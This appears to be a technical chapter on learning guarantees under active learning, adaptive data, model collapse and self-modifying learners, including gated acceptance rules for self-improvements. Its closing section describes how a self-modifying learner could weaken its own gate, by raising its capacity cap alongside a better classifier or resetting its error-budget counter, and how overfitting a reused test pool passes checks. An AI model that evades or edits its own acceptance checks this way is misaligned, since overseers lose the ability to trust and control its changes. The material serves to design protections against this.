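In *active learning*, the learner has a large supply of unlabelled photos and chooses which ones people should label, which can save a lot of labelling. If the seabass photos are exactly those above some unknown brightness, a learner with a million unlabelled photos can find the cut-off by binary search with about 20 labels.

A common strategy is to fit a classifier, ask about the photo closest to its boundary, refit and repeat. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, constructs a case where this strategy never recovers from a bad start. The classifier is a brightness threshold that labels everything above it "seabass", and the photos fall into four groups:

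| Group | Share of photos | True label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark | 45% | Not seabass |
| Dim | 5% | Seabass |
| Medium | 5% | Darker half not seabass, brighter half seabass |
| Bright | 45% | Seabass |

The best threshold lies between the dark and dim photos. It mislabels only the darker half of the medium photos, so its error is 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of the medium group mislabels all the dim photos, for an error of 5%.

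Suppose the learner starts with the labels of ten random photos. With probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, all ten come from the dark and bright groups, and the first boundary falls somewhere between them. Say it falls in the darker half of the medium group. The learner requests the label of a photo there, which is "not seabass". Every threshold that fits the labels now lies above that photo, so the learner never requests the label of a dim one. Its boundary approaches the middle of the medium group, and its error settles at 5% no matter how many labels it requests.

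The learner's training error stays at zero because its threshold agrees with every label it has seen. A certificate that adds an ordinary margin to this training error becomes false once the margin drops below 5 points. Random sampling would almost always have found the best threshold. Among 1,000 random photos, about 50 are dim and about 25 are in the darker half of the medium group, so the best threshold would have the lower empirical error.

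Querying near the boundary can do worse than random sampling even without an unlucky start. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang prove this for logistic regression in high dimensions, where it can happen even when the labels contain no noise and the learner queries around the ideal boundary.

Dasgupta also describes a remedy, an algorithm called DHM. It keeps every threshold that the labels have not clearly ruled out. When the surviving thresholds disagree about a photo, it requests the label, and otherwise it fills in the label they agree on. In the example, it does request labels for dim photos, because thresholds on both sides of them survive the first ten labels. Some of the filled-in labels may be wrong, but they change the empirical error of all surviving thresholds by the same amount, so they don't affect how those thresholds rank. DHM therefore has a learning guarantee, but its empirical errors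 cannot serve as an error certificate.

The savings are also smaller when no model in the class is perfect. Suppose the best one has error $\nu$, and the learner wants to come within a much smaller $\varepsilon$ of it. For any active learner, there is a distribution on which the number of labels needed grows like $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling. With $\nu=2.5\%$, active learning can save a factor of about $1/\nu=40$, ignoring constants, instead of the 50,000 in the binary search.

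### Weighting each label by its probability

A learner can estimate true errors from a biased selection if it selects at random and records the probabilities. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, let photos arrive one at a time. For photo $t$, the learner picks a probability $p_t$, which may depend on the photo and on everything seen so far. It then asks for the label with that probability and gives the labelled photo a weight of $1/p_t$. With $Q_t=1$ if it asked and 0 otherwise, the estimated error of a model $h$ after $T$ photos is

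$$\hat L_T(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\mathbf 1\{h(x_t)\ne y_t\}.$$

The estimate is unbiased because $Q_t/p_t$ has expected value 1 given the past and the photo. If the learner requests labels for one in ten dim photos, each labelled dim photo counts ten times in the estimate.

Suppose 10,000 photos arrive in Dasgupta's example, and the learner requests the label of every medium photo and of a random 10% of the rest. It requests about 1,450 labels in total. The table gives expected values.

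| | Threshold in the medium group | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelled photos in the selection | 50 | 250 |
| Unweighted error | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| Weighted error | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Standard error of the weighted estimate | 0.71 points | 0.16 points |
| Standard error with 1,450 random labels | 0.57 points | 0.41 points |

Weighting gives the right errors and reverses the ranking of the two thresholds. But each labelled dim photo moves the estimate ten times as much as a medium one, so the worse threshold's error is harder to estimate than it would be if the photos to label were chosen at random. The difference between the two errors has a standard error of about 0.72 points under both ways of choosing photos, so the learner gained nothing in this comparison by concentrating on medium photos.

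The variance grows as the probabilities shrink. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every $p_t$ is at least $p_{\min}$ and the class $H$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the weighted errors are within

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of the true ones. For a single model, 10,000 photos and $p_{\min}=0.1$, the margin is 27 points, compared with 1.4 if people had labelled every photo. The bound is pessimistic because it depends only on the largest possible weight and ignores how rarely such a weight occurs.

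*Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound with a better dependence on the weights. It studies learners that choose an action in each situation and see only that action's outcome, such as a program that picks a camera setting for each fish. Ordinary empirical error minimization can lose its guarantees on such data. With weighting, the excess error falls like $\sqrt{\gamma/T}$ for classes that are not too rich, where $\gamma$ is the average over time of the largest possible weight. If the learner explores less and less, so that the smallest probability of any action at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, this rate is $T^{-1/4}$. Halving the excess error then takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

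### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the team tests one finished classifier, computes a 95% interval for its error after every batch of labels, and stops when the interval excludes 50%. If the classifier is only guessing, ten equally spaced checks with ordinary normal intervals give about a 19% chance of a false success. If the team keeps checking indefinitely, the chance rises to 100%. Each interval is valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but the team stops when the data look unusual.

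A *confidence sequence* is a sequence of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$ that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The team can then look after each label and stop by any rule, or by none. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula. For data between 0 and 1, such as a model's mistakes, the interval after $t$ labels is the sample average plus or minus

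$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}.$$

The proof uses a *martingale*, a running total whose expected next change is zero given everything so far. Let $S_t$ be the number of mistakes after $t$ photos minus the number expected, $tL_D(h)$. For any fixed $\lambda>0$, the quantity $e^{\lambda S_t-\lambda^2t/8}$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. It starts at 1, and on average it never grows. By an inequality due to Jean Ville, the probability that such wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. So, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for all $t$ at once,

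$$S_t<\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda t}{8}.$$

Dividing by $t$ leaves a margin that never falls below $\lambda/8$. Howard and colleagues therefore split time into periods, each twice as long as the last, and use a smaller $\lambda$ in each new period. They divide the failure probability among the periods, much as structural risk minimization divides it among classes. Only about $\log_2 t$ periods have begun by time $t$, which is why the formula contains the logarithm of a logarithm.

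| Labels | 95% margin, size fixed in advance | 95% margin, any stopping rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.22 points |

Being able to stop at any time thus makes the interval about 50% to 60% wider here. Some widening is unavoidable because no confidence sequence can shrink faster than about $\sqrt{(\ln\ln t)/t}$, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes.

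The argument requires only the martingale property, so it also works for importance-weighted errors. A learner can therefore choose which labels to request, record the probability of each request, and stop at any time. With a minimum request probability of $p_{\min}=0.1$, the interval from the simple formula becomes ten times wider, although versions that adapt to the observed variance do better. These results assume that the model is fixed before the test begins. If the team revises the model in response to interim results, it also needs a method that accounts for adaptive queries.

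### Data that grow or depend on each other

The guarantees for adaptive queries assumed that the data were complete before the first query. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) gives the first bounds for data that keep arriving. A mechanism answers the analyst's queries using the data it has so far, with added noise. The analyst starts when the mechanism has $n_0$ points and can keep asking queries until it has $n$ points. Both the queries and their timing may depend on earlier answers.

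Marchant and Rubinstein's bound is Jung and colleagues' transfer theorem with one new factor. In that theorem, the privacy parameter $\delta$ adds $2d$ to the error and $\delta/d$ to the failure probability, for any positive $d$. When the data grow, the new bound multiplies $2d$ by the growth ratio $n/n_0$, which adds little error if $\delta$ is tiny. If $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $\delta/d$ is set to 1%, tripling the data raises that term from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. The tolerance for the distance between answers and sample averages may also tighten as data arrive. For a fixed growth ratio and queries in batches, the amount of data needed still grows like the square root of the number of queries. In numerical comparisons with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and data that tripled, their method could generally answer more queries than methods that used fresh data for each batch.

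The theorem still requires new points to be drawn independently from one distribution. The analyst can choose when to ask for more photos but not which ones come next, so the theorem does not cover active learning.

Correlated data, such as photos of fish that travel in shoals, require a different condition. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) allows any dependence between points but restricts the queries. A query is $(\varepsilon,\gamma)$-*concentrated* if its average on a new dataset from the same process is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average, except with probability at most $\gamma$. By Hoeffding's inequality, every query on a dataset of $n$ independent points is concentrated with $\gamma=2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

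If the analyst fixes the queries in advance, sample averages answer them accurately by definition. Rapoport and colleagues prove that mechanisms that add independent noise to sample averages can answer only about $n$ adaptive queries, even if the queries are as concentrated as they would be for independent data. For independent data, the limit is about $n^2$.

The attack uses a dataset of $1/\varepsilon$ distinct points, each repeated $\varepsilon n$ times, and a single hidden number determines all of them. With 10,000 photos and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dataset has 100 distinct photos, each repeated 100 times. Each query gives random values of 0 or 1 to the candidates for one of the 100 photos, and 0 to everything else. Its average never exceeds 0.01, so it is concentrated. But the answers are slightly correlated with the values on the true photo, and after roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries,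 up to a logarithmic factor, the analyst can identify that photo and hence the whole dataset. A final query with the value 1 on exactly the photos in the dataset has a sample average of 1 and a true average near 0.

A simple noise mechanism nearly matches this limit, so only a different kind of mechanism or stronger assumptions about the data could do much better. The concentration condition is also hard to verify, because it concerns other datasets the process might have produced, and the team usually has only one.

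### Training on the learner's own output

Suppose the team measures 100 seabass whose lengths have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Their average has a standard error of 1 cm. The team then fits a normal distribution to these lengths, generates 9,900 more from it and pools all 10,000. The usual formula for independent fish now gives a standard error of 0.1 cm, but the estimate is no more accurate than before, because the generated lengths scatter around the first estimate, even if it is off, and add no information about fish beyond the first 100 measurements.

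Repeating this process can lead to *model collapse*, a progressive loss of quality as models train on the output of earlier models. If each model trains only on the latest output, its sampling error adds to the errors already in that output. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the test error then grows without limit, but that its expected value stays bounded if each model trains on all data accumulated so far.

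Turgeman and Tirer (2026) give exact results for estimating a normal distribution from accumulated data in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. If only the first sample is real and the rest is generated, the expected squared error of the mean always stays between one and two times its initial value, so the learner would have done better to keep its first estimate. When all batches have the same size, the error approaches $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its initial value. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) also find this limit in *Learning from Synthetic Data*.

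Researchers disagree about whether accumulating data prevents model collapse or only delays it, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work on both sides. They disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a bounded error still counts as collapse if it stays constant while the dataset grows.

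Fresh real data change the result, even if nobody can tell them from generated data. Let $\alpha_t$ be the expected generated share of batch $t$, $n_t$ the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is newly added real data. If all batches are the same size, it is enough for real data to make up a constant 1% of each batch. A share that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ is also enough, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ is not.

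Convergence can be extremely slow. When generated data make up less than half of each batch, the squared error falls like $1/N$, as it does with real data. When the generated fraction $\alpha$ is above half, the error falls like $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% is generated, and about $10^{15}$ times as much if 99% is. In a pool of a million points, 90% to 95% of them generated, removing the generated points would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

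Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10. When they added only generated images, quality never exceeded that of the first model, but the decline stayed bounded. When every batch included some real images, quality was always better than the first model's, and more real images helped more. Unlike in the theory, quality eventually stopped improving when the share of generated images was large. The normal model includes only the error from finite samples, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error, which concern how well a model can represent and learn the distribution.

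Amin and colleagues also study classifiers. In each round, new photos arrive from $D$, and each label comes from the previous model with probability $\alpha$ and is correct otherwise. When $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2, most new labels are wrong wherever the previous model is wrong. Repeatedly minimizing the empirical error can then stop improving the model, even for brightness thresholds when one threshold is perfect. The usual guarantee for finite VC dimension therefore fails.

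Other algorithms succeed for every class of finite VC dimension, as long as some labels are real. Amin and colleagues ignore computing time, however. These algorithms can use the learner's record of its earlier models. A label that contradicts the previous model must have come from nature, because nothing else in this setting can cause a disagreement.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the system generates questions aimed at the model's current weaknesses, and a strong separate labeller answers them. These outside answers can add information, but the questions do not follow the distribution of users' questions, so the model's accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy in use.

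### When the learner cannot supply a probability

Importance weighting, including Bibaut and colleagues' version, requires a known, positive selection probability for each point. Mechanisms for growing data and confidence sequences for ordinary averages do not require these probabilities, because they assume the learner has no influence over which points arrive. DHM also works without them, but it gives no certificate.

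If a learner always asks about the photo closest to its boundary, every other photo has zero probability of being chosen, and no weight can compensate for photos that never appear. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011), on classifying variable stars, points out that training data in astronomy rarely cover every region where the classifier has to work. Even with full coverage, weights are harder to derive when the learner chooses from a fixed pool than when photos arrive one at a time. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the fixed pool as the more common case in applications.

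The team can try to estimate missing probabilities by comparing the selected photos with the unselected ones, but this is difficult when each photo has many measurements. Errors in the probabilities cause errors in the result. In Dasgupta's example, suppose the learner assumes it labelled 10% of the dim photos but actually labelled 5%. The weighted error of the worse threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the two thresholds appear equally good. For generated examples, the correct weight is the true density divided by the model's density, so computing it would require knowing the distribution the learner is trying to learn.

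Without valid weights, the team can estimate the error only on the mixture of data that the learner collected. To certify the error on $D$, it needs a separate random sample from $D$. With 1,000 such photos, none used in training or selection, the margin is again 4.3 points, whatever the learner did with the rest. Alternatively, the team can require the learner to request a label for each arriving photo with at least a small probability, such as 5%, and to log that probability each time. This requirement must be in place from the start, because the probabilities cannot be reconstructed from the labels alone.

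## When the learner rewrites its own hypothesis class

By Friday, the seabass team that had started with rectangles on Monday had a program that could invent new classes of classifier, which nobody had listed or weighted in advance. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first posted in 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) ask when such a learner keeps its guarantee that a sample size known in advance is enough. Their condition concerns every class the learner could come to use, including those it never uses.

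### Five kinds of self-change

Wang and colleagues divide a learner into five parts and study changes to one part at a time:

- the learning algorithm, such as its step sizes or stopping rule
- the representation, meaning the hypothesis class and the measurements it uses
- the architecture, such as the depth and wiring of a neural network
- the substrate, meaning the type of computer and its memory
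- the rule that proposes and approves changes, which they call metacognitive.

The learner makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its *utility*, a score computed from its data and current state. The idea comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Most of these changes affect the guarantee only through the hypothesis class. A new architecture affects it by changing which functions the learner can compute. A new learning algorithm cannot provide a guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension, because the lower bound holds for every algorithm. If the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee holds for any new algorithm that still returns a model with nearly the lowest empirical error. Moving to another general-purpose computer changes only the running time.

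Losing memory is an exception. Wang and colleagues consider a learner with a fixed number $N$ of memory states, which can return at most $N$ different classifiers. The task is to learn thresholds on the whole numbers, a class of VC dimension 1. If the data are spread evenly over a long range of numbers, some threshold differs from each of the $N$ classifiers on at least about $1/(2N)$ of the data, and more examples cannot reduce the error on that threshold below this level.

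### The reachable envelope

A class is *reachable* if the learner could come to use it, on some sample and at some time, by following its own rule for changing itself. The *reachable envelope* is the union of all reachable classes:

$$G=\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}}H.$$

The boundary theorem states that the learning guarantee survives self-modification if and only if $G$ has finite VC dimension.

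**If.** Let $K$ be the VC dimension of $G$. By uniform convergence, a sample size of order $(K+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for every model in $G$ to have an empirical error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. Any class the learner ends up with is a subset of $G$, so the model with the lowest empirical error in that class has a true error within $2\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class.

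**Only if.** If $G$ has infinite VC dimension, it shatters a set of $2m$ points for every sample size $m$. As in the proof of the fundamental theorem, any learner then has at least a 1/7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more on some labelling that a model in $G$ fits perfectly. So no sample size is enough for every distribution.

Suppose the learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the degree by one whenever this improves the fit. The class of degree $n$ has VC dimension $n+1$, so the learner's current class is always learnable. But the envelope, the union of all the classes the learner can reach, contains polynomials of every degree. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the guarantee fails. If the rule forbids degrees above 49, the envelope has VC dimension 50 and the guarantee holds, whichever permitted degrees the learner chooses.

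### How much the theorem adds

The proof applies the fundamental theorem to a union of classes. Wang and colleagues add the observation that this union is the class that matters. The first version of their paper required only a common limit on the VC dimension of each reachable class, which is not enough. For example, a learner that replaces its whole class with a single new classifier every day always uses a class of VC dimension 0, but if it could have reached any classifier, the union of its reachable classes has infinite VC dimension. The later version states the theorem for the union and warns that limiting the VC dimension of each architecture separately does not limit that of the union.

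If the learner can reach only a known, finite number of classes, a limit on each class is nearly enough. A million classes together produce at most a million times as many labellings as the richest one, which adds only about 14 to the numerator of the squared margin.

The envelope must also contain the classifiers that the learner would have added on other samples. Consider a learner that starts with rectangles and adds one classifier that fits its sample perfectly. On each sample, the final class has VC dimension at most 5. With 10,000 photos, a team that used 5 instead of the envelope's VC dimension would claim a margin of about 3 points, taking the unknown constant in the bound to be 1. But if the labels are coin flips, the added classifier has a training error of zero and a true error of 50%.

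No general procedure can compute the envelope from a learner's code, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so in practice a team has to impose one.

A finite VC dimension also does not ensure a useful guarantee. A learner whose models must fit into one megabyte has a finite envelope, since there are about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ such models. But the union bound requires about 1.1 billion photos to bring the uniform margin down to 5 percentage points.

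Wang and colleagues also prove that the learning guarantee can collapse. They assume that the learner can always find a change that raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the fit, and that its utility strictly increases with capacity. The learner then accepts one enlargement after another, and its envelope has infinite VC dimension, which destroys the guarantee. This follows almost directly from assuming a utility that rewards added capacity, and few designers would choose such a utility.

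The polynomial learner has the same problem even without a reward for capacity. If it only minimizes training error, it stops once that error is zero. On $m$ distinct points the labels change at most $m-1$ times, so a polynomial of degree $m-1$ always suffices, and some samples require that degree. With $m$ examples, the envelope therefore has VC dimension $m$, so capacity grows as fast as the data. In one of Wang and colleagues' numerical experiments, a learner with unlimited growth ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a capped learner. This illustrates ordinary overfitting but does not test the theorem, which concerns the worst distribution.

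*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) later cited the theorem as the foundation for its finding that changes to a *harness* (the prompts, tools and code around a language model whose weights stay fixed) cannot take the model beyond its capability limits. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it concerns how much data a learner needs, not which tasks its models can perform. A class with a single model has VC dimension 0, and that model may be perfect. Raising the VC dimension of the envelope weakens the guarantee.

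### The Two-Gate rule

To impose an envelope, the team fixes a set of models $G_K$ with VC dimension at most $K$ before it sees the validation data. The initial class must lie inside it. The learner may then replace its model $h_{\text{old}}$ with a model $h_{\text{new}}$ from a new class only if the change passes two gates:

1. The error on the validation set $V$ falls by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen minimum improvement.
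2. The new class lies entirely inside $G_K$.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the uniform margin of $G_K$ on the validation set, which is $\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ validation points, up to a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change satisfies

$$L_D(h_{\text{new}})\le L_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon\le L_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon-\tau\le L_D(h_{\text{old}})-\tau.$$

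Every accepted change therefore reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. Since the true error cannot fall below the lowest error in the envelope, $L^*$, the learner can accept at most $(L_D(h_0)-L^*)/\tau$ changes, where $h_0$ is the initial model. For example, if the initial error is 20%, $L^*$ is 5% and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, the learner can accept at most 15 changes.

One validation set is enough for the whole process. The margin $\varepsilon$ covers all models in $G_K$ at once, so the chain of inequalities holds for any sequence of candidates from $G_K$, even if each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones.

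The paper is not entirely clear about whether the learner may use validation results to decide what to propose. The main text allows adaptive reuse of the validation set if the envelope and the thresholds were fixed first, while Appendix C seems stricter about where proposals come from. The proof supports the more permissive reading. It does not depend on how a candidate arose, so the inequalities would still hold if the learner saw every validation score or even trained on the validation labels, as long as $G_K$, $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ do not depend on the validation data. The stricter condition becomes necessary if the team replaces $\varepsilon$ with a narrower margin, such as the one for two models fixed in advance.

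This freedom requires a high threshold for changes. When $\tau$ is positive, a change must bring an improvement of more than $2\varepsilon$. The table lists $2\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence, with the unknown constant set to 1.

| Cap on VC dimension | 5,000 validation points | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 20.6 points | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |
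| 1,000 | 89.6 points | 28.3 points | 6.3 points |

With a cap of 50 and 50,000 validation examples, a change must improve accuracy by more than 6.5 percentage points. Most useful changes to a mature classifier are much smaller. If $\tau$ is 1 percentage point and the initial validation error is 20%, only two changes can pass, because a third would require a negative error. The limit of 15 is therefore far from tight here.

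Counting transcripts gives a lower threshold in this case and needs no envelope. Suppose the learner never sees the validation data and gets only a yes or no for each of 1,000 proposals, of which at most four succeed. With 50,000 validation examples, the margin is then about 1.8 percentage points, so a change must improve validation accuracy by 3.7 points plus $\tau$. If the initial validation error is 20% and $\tau$ is 1 point, each accepted change removes at least 4.7 points of error, so at most four can pass, as assumed. The lower threshold requires the team to hide the scores from the learner.

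The Two-Gate rule guarantees that the final model is close to the best one in the *final class*, but not that it is close to the best in the whole envelope. The first version of the paper stated the stronger guarantee, which does not follow because the gate might reject every proposal and leave the learner with rectangles when the envelope contains a perfect polynomial. A learner that minimized the empirical error over all of $G_K$ from the start would have the stronger guarantee. Under the Two-Gate rule, rewriting the class can make the search computationally easier, but it does not reduce the amount of data needed.

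### Certificates for an infinite envelope

The "only if" half of the boundary theorem rules out a single sample size that works for every model in the envelope, but not an error certificate or nonuniform learning, the weaker guarantees that structural risk minimization (SRM) gives for polynomials of every degree.

The same is possible in principle for any self-modifying program. Every model a computer can return has a finite description, so the envelope is countable, and a countable set of models is always nonuniformly learnable. But the learner must choose its models suitably. If it only minimizes the empirical error over an envelope of infinite VC dimension, then by Sterkenburg's theorem even the nonuniform guarantee fails.

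A simple alternative to a penalty is a cap that grows with the data. Wang and colleagues suggest a cap proportional to $\sqrt m$ for $m$ training examples. If the cap equals $\sqrt m$, it is 100 with 10,000 photos and 1,000 with a million, while the uniform margin falls from about 10 points to 3. The cap grows without limit, so every polynomial eventually falls under it. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives a separate guarantee for each sample size rather than a learning guarantee for one fixed class. If the learner minimizes the empirical error over all hypotheses under the current cap, the result is again nonuniform learning.

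An error certificate from SRM requires weights that somebody fixed before seeing the data, which seems impossible for classes that nobody has thought of yet. But the team can fix a language instead of a list. Suppose it weights classes by description length, as SRM can do for single models, so that a class whose shortest program has $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. These weights cover all classes that anyone could ever define in the language. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the margin is then, up to a constant,

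$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\ell\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The learner may invent the class after studying the sample, because the class already had a weight in the language. For a class of VC dimension 50 and 100,000 photos, again with a constant of 1, the margin would be 2.3 points if the team had fixed this class alone in advance. If the learner invents the class, the margin is 4.4 points when the description takes 200 bits and 33 points when it takes 2,000 bytes of code. Code that existed before the data, such as a standard software library, can be part of the language and does not increase the margin.

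The team also needs an upper bound on $d$, which may be hard to find for a class that a program has just generated. Weighting individual models by the length of their programs avoids this problem, since a single model has VC dimension 0.

The learner must not shorten its descriptions by changing the language to suit the sample. If it could add a one-symbol name for whichever class did best, it would in effect give that class a large weight after seeing the data. It may still define new terms if it counts the length of the definitions. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) counts definitions this way for an agent that builds its own library of reusable routines, all of which remain combinations of terms in one fixed language. Suppose a pattern of 20 symbols occurs five times, with two places that vary. Replacing each occurrence with a name and two arguments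 saves 17 symbols, or 85 in total. The definition takes 20 symbols, so the description becomes 65 symbols shorter.

Sengupta notes a similar danger for PAC-Bayes bounds. If an agent reuses its own evolving behaviour as the prior, the prior is no longer independent of the data, so his design keeps the prior fixed. He adds that an agent that violates a theorem's assumptions loses the guarantee but may still generalize well.

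### Sequential tests with a shared error budget

A team can also test each proposed change on fresh data, which removes the need for an envelope. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a statistical test takes the place of the Gödel machine's formal proof. The learner may search in any way, but a change takes effect only after the following steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, the current model and the scoring rule.
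2. Reserve a failure probability $\alpha_k$ for this test, the $k$-th so far, and record it permanently.
3. Draw fresh examples and score both models on the same ones.
4. Accept the candidate only if the test shows an improvement at level $\alpha_k$. Otherwise keep the current model.

Given everything that happened before test $k$, a change that brings no improvement passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. If the $\alpha_k$ sum to at most $\delta$, then by the union bound the probability of *ever* accepting such a change is at most $\delta$. One suitable choice is $\alpha_k=\delta/(k(k+1))$, which sums to $\delta$ over infinitely many tests. Each test can use the betting argument behind confidence sequences, so the team can stop it as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

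This proof doesn't depend on VC dimension or on how the learner searches, but the tests need a lot of data. With $\delta=5\%$, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 236,000 fresh examples to have a 90% chance of detecting a true improvement of 1 percentage point at the first attempt, and 368,000 at the tenth. If the two models rarely disagree, tests that take this into account can need far fewer examples.

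Wu and colleagues ran the procedure on an image classifier with 100 categories. The first candidate was right on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws where the old model was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old model was right, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher on the development data, but it was right in only 401 disagreements and wrong in 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate held-out images, the accepted model had 77.4% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the original.

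Both tests drew images with replacement from one pool of about 50,000. Wu and colleagues note that the certificate therefore covers accuracy on that pool, not on new images. A learner that adapts to the pool, as the majority-vote attack does, could pass test after test by truly improving its accuracy on the pool without improving on new images.

In a simulation with 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, Wu and colleagues compared a learner using this gate with one that accepted any change that looked better on eight examples. The ungated learner made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, and the gated learner made none. Their final success rates were 75.8% and 77.7%, respectively, and the gated learner used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5% level, without a shared budget, did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In other simulations,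 the shared budget reduced errors from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. It also blocked some useful changes, and the final utility was lower.

A shared budget can eventually stop progress. Suppose the evidence in each test is limited, so that a real improvement is at most $B$ times as likely to pass as a useless change. Then the $k$-th test accepts with probability at most $B\alpha_k$, and the expected number of acceptances over the learner's lifetime is at most $B\delta$. To keep improving, the learner needs tests with more and more evidence.

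False acceptances can accumulate when candidates don't share an error budget. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could lead to ten false acceptances on average. Its test starts with a wealth of 1 and uses only problems that exactly one of the current and new versions solves. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses, and accepts the change if the wealth reaches 20, as it does after eight straight wins from the start.

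ZayxShawn tried this on small language models that edited their own instructions and were scored on the same 40 problems in every round. Under the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score, the models kept about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no improvement on a fresh set of problems. The betting test accepted only the one edit known to help. Because the 40 problems were reused to generate later candidates, the proof does not cover the whole loop, and ZayxShawn treats the rest as an empirical question.

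Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that if each accepted change comes with a lower bound on its gain, and the failure probabilities of all steps sum to at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the total improvement is at least the sum of the lower bounds. Their rule is also called Two-Gate but has no capacity cap. It requires a large enough gain on tasks that the agent used to fail and a small enough average change on tasks it used to solve.

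That rule treats the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss, so it accepts no changes once the agent's success rate is above a certain ceiling. Suppose the agent fails 3% of its tasks, the permitted change is 5 points and the estimation errors total 1 point. The ceiling is then about 94%, and the agent already succeeds on 97% of tasks, so the rule cannot accept any further change, even a good one. Cai and colleagues show that a rule measuring each candidate's actual losses can go beyond this ceiling.

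### Who guards the gate?

All these guarantees assume that the learner cannot weaken the test. If it can raise the cap in the Two-Gate rule, the envelope includes everything it could reach after raising it. A change to the cap alone would not pass the validation gate, because it leaves the error unchanged. But the learner could propose a better classifier and a higher cap together, and that proposal might pass both gates.

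Wang and colleagues therefore make the guarantee conditional on *gate integrity*, which means that the acceptance rule is either fixed or can change only in ways that keep the learner inside the same envelope. A learner could safely make the rule stricter, for example by lowering the cap. Raising the cap would require a new argument and, if the validation data influenced the decision, new data.

Wu and colleagues protect more components from the learner, which cannot modify the scoring program, the access to the test data, the test itself or the record of how much of the error budget it has spent. The record needs protection because a restart that set $k$ back to 1 would give the learner a new error budget. Changing what the test measures requires a separate justification, since a certificate under the old measure does not justify adopting a new measure.

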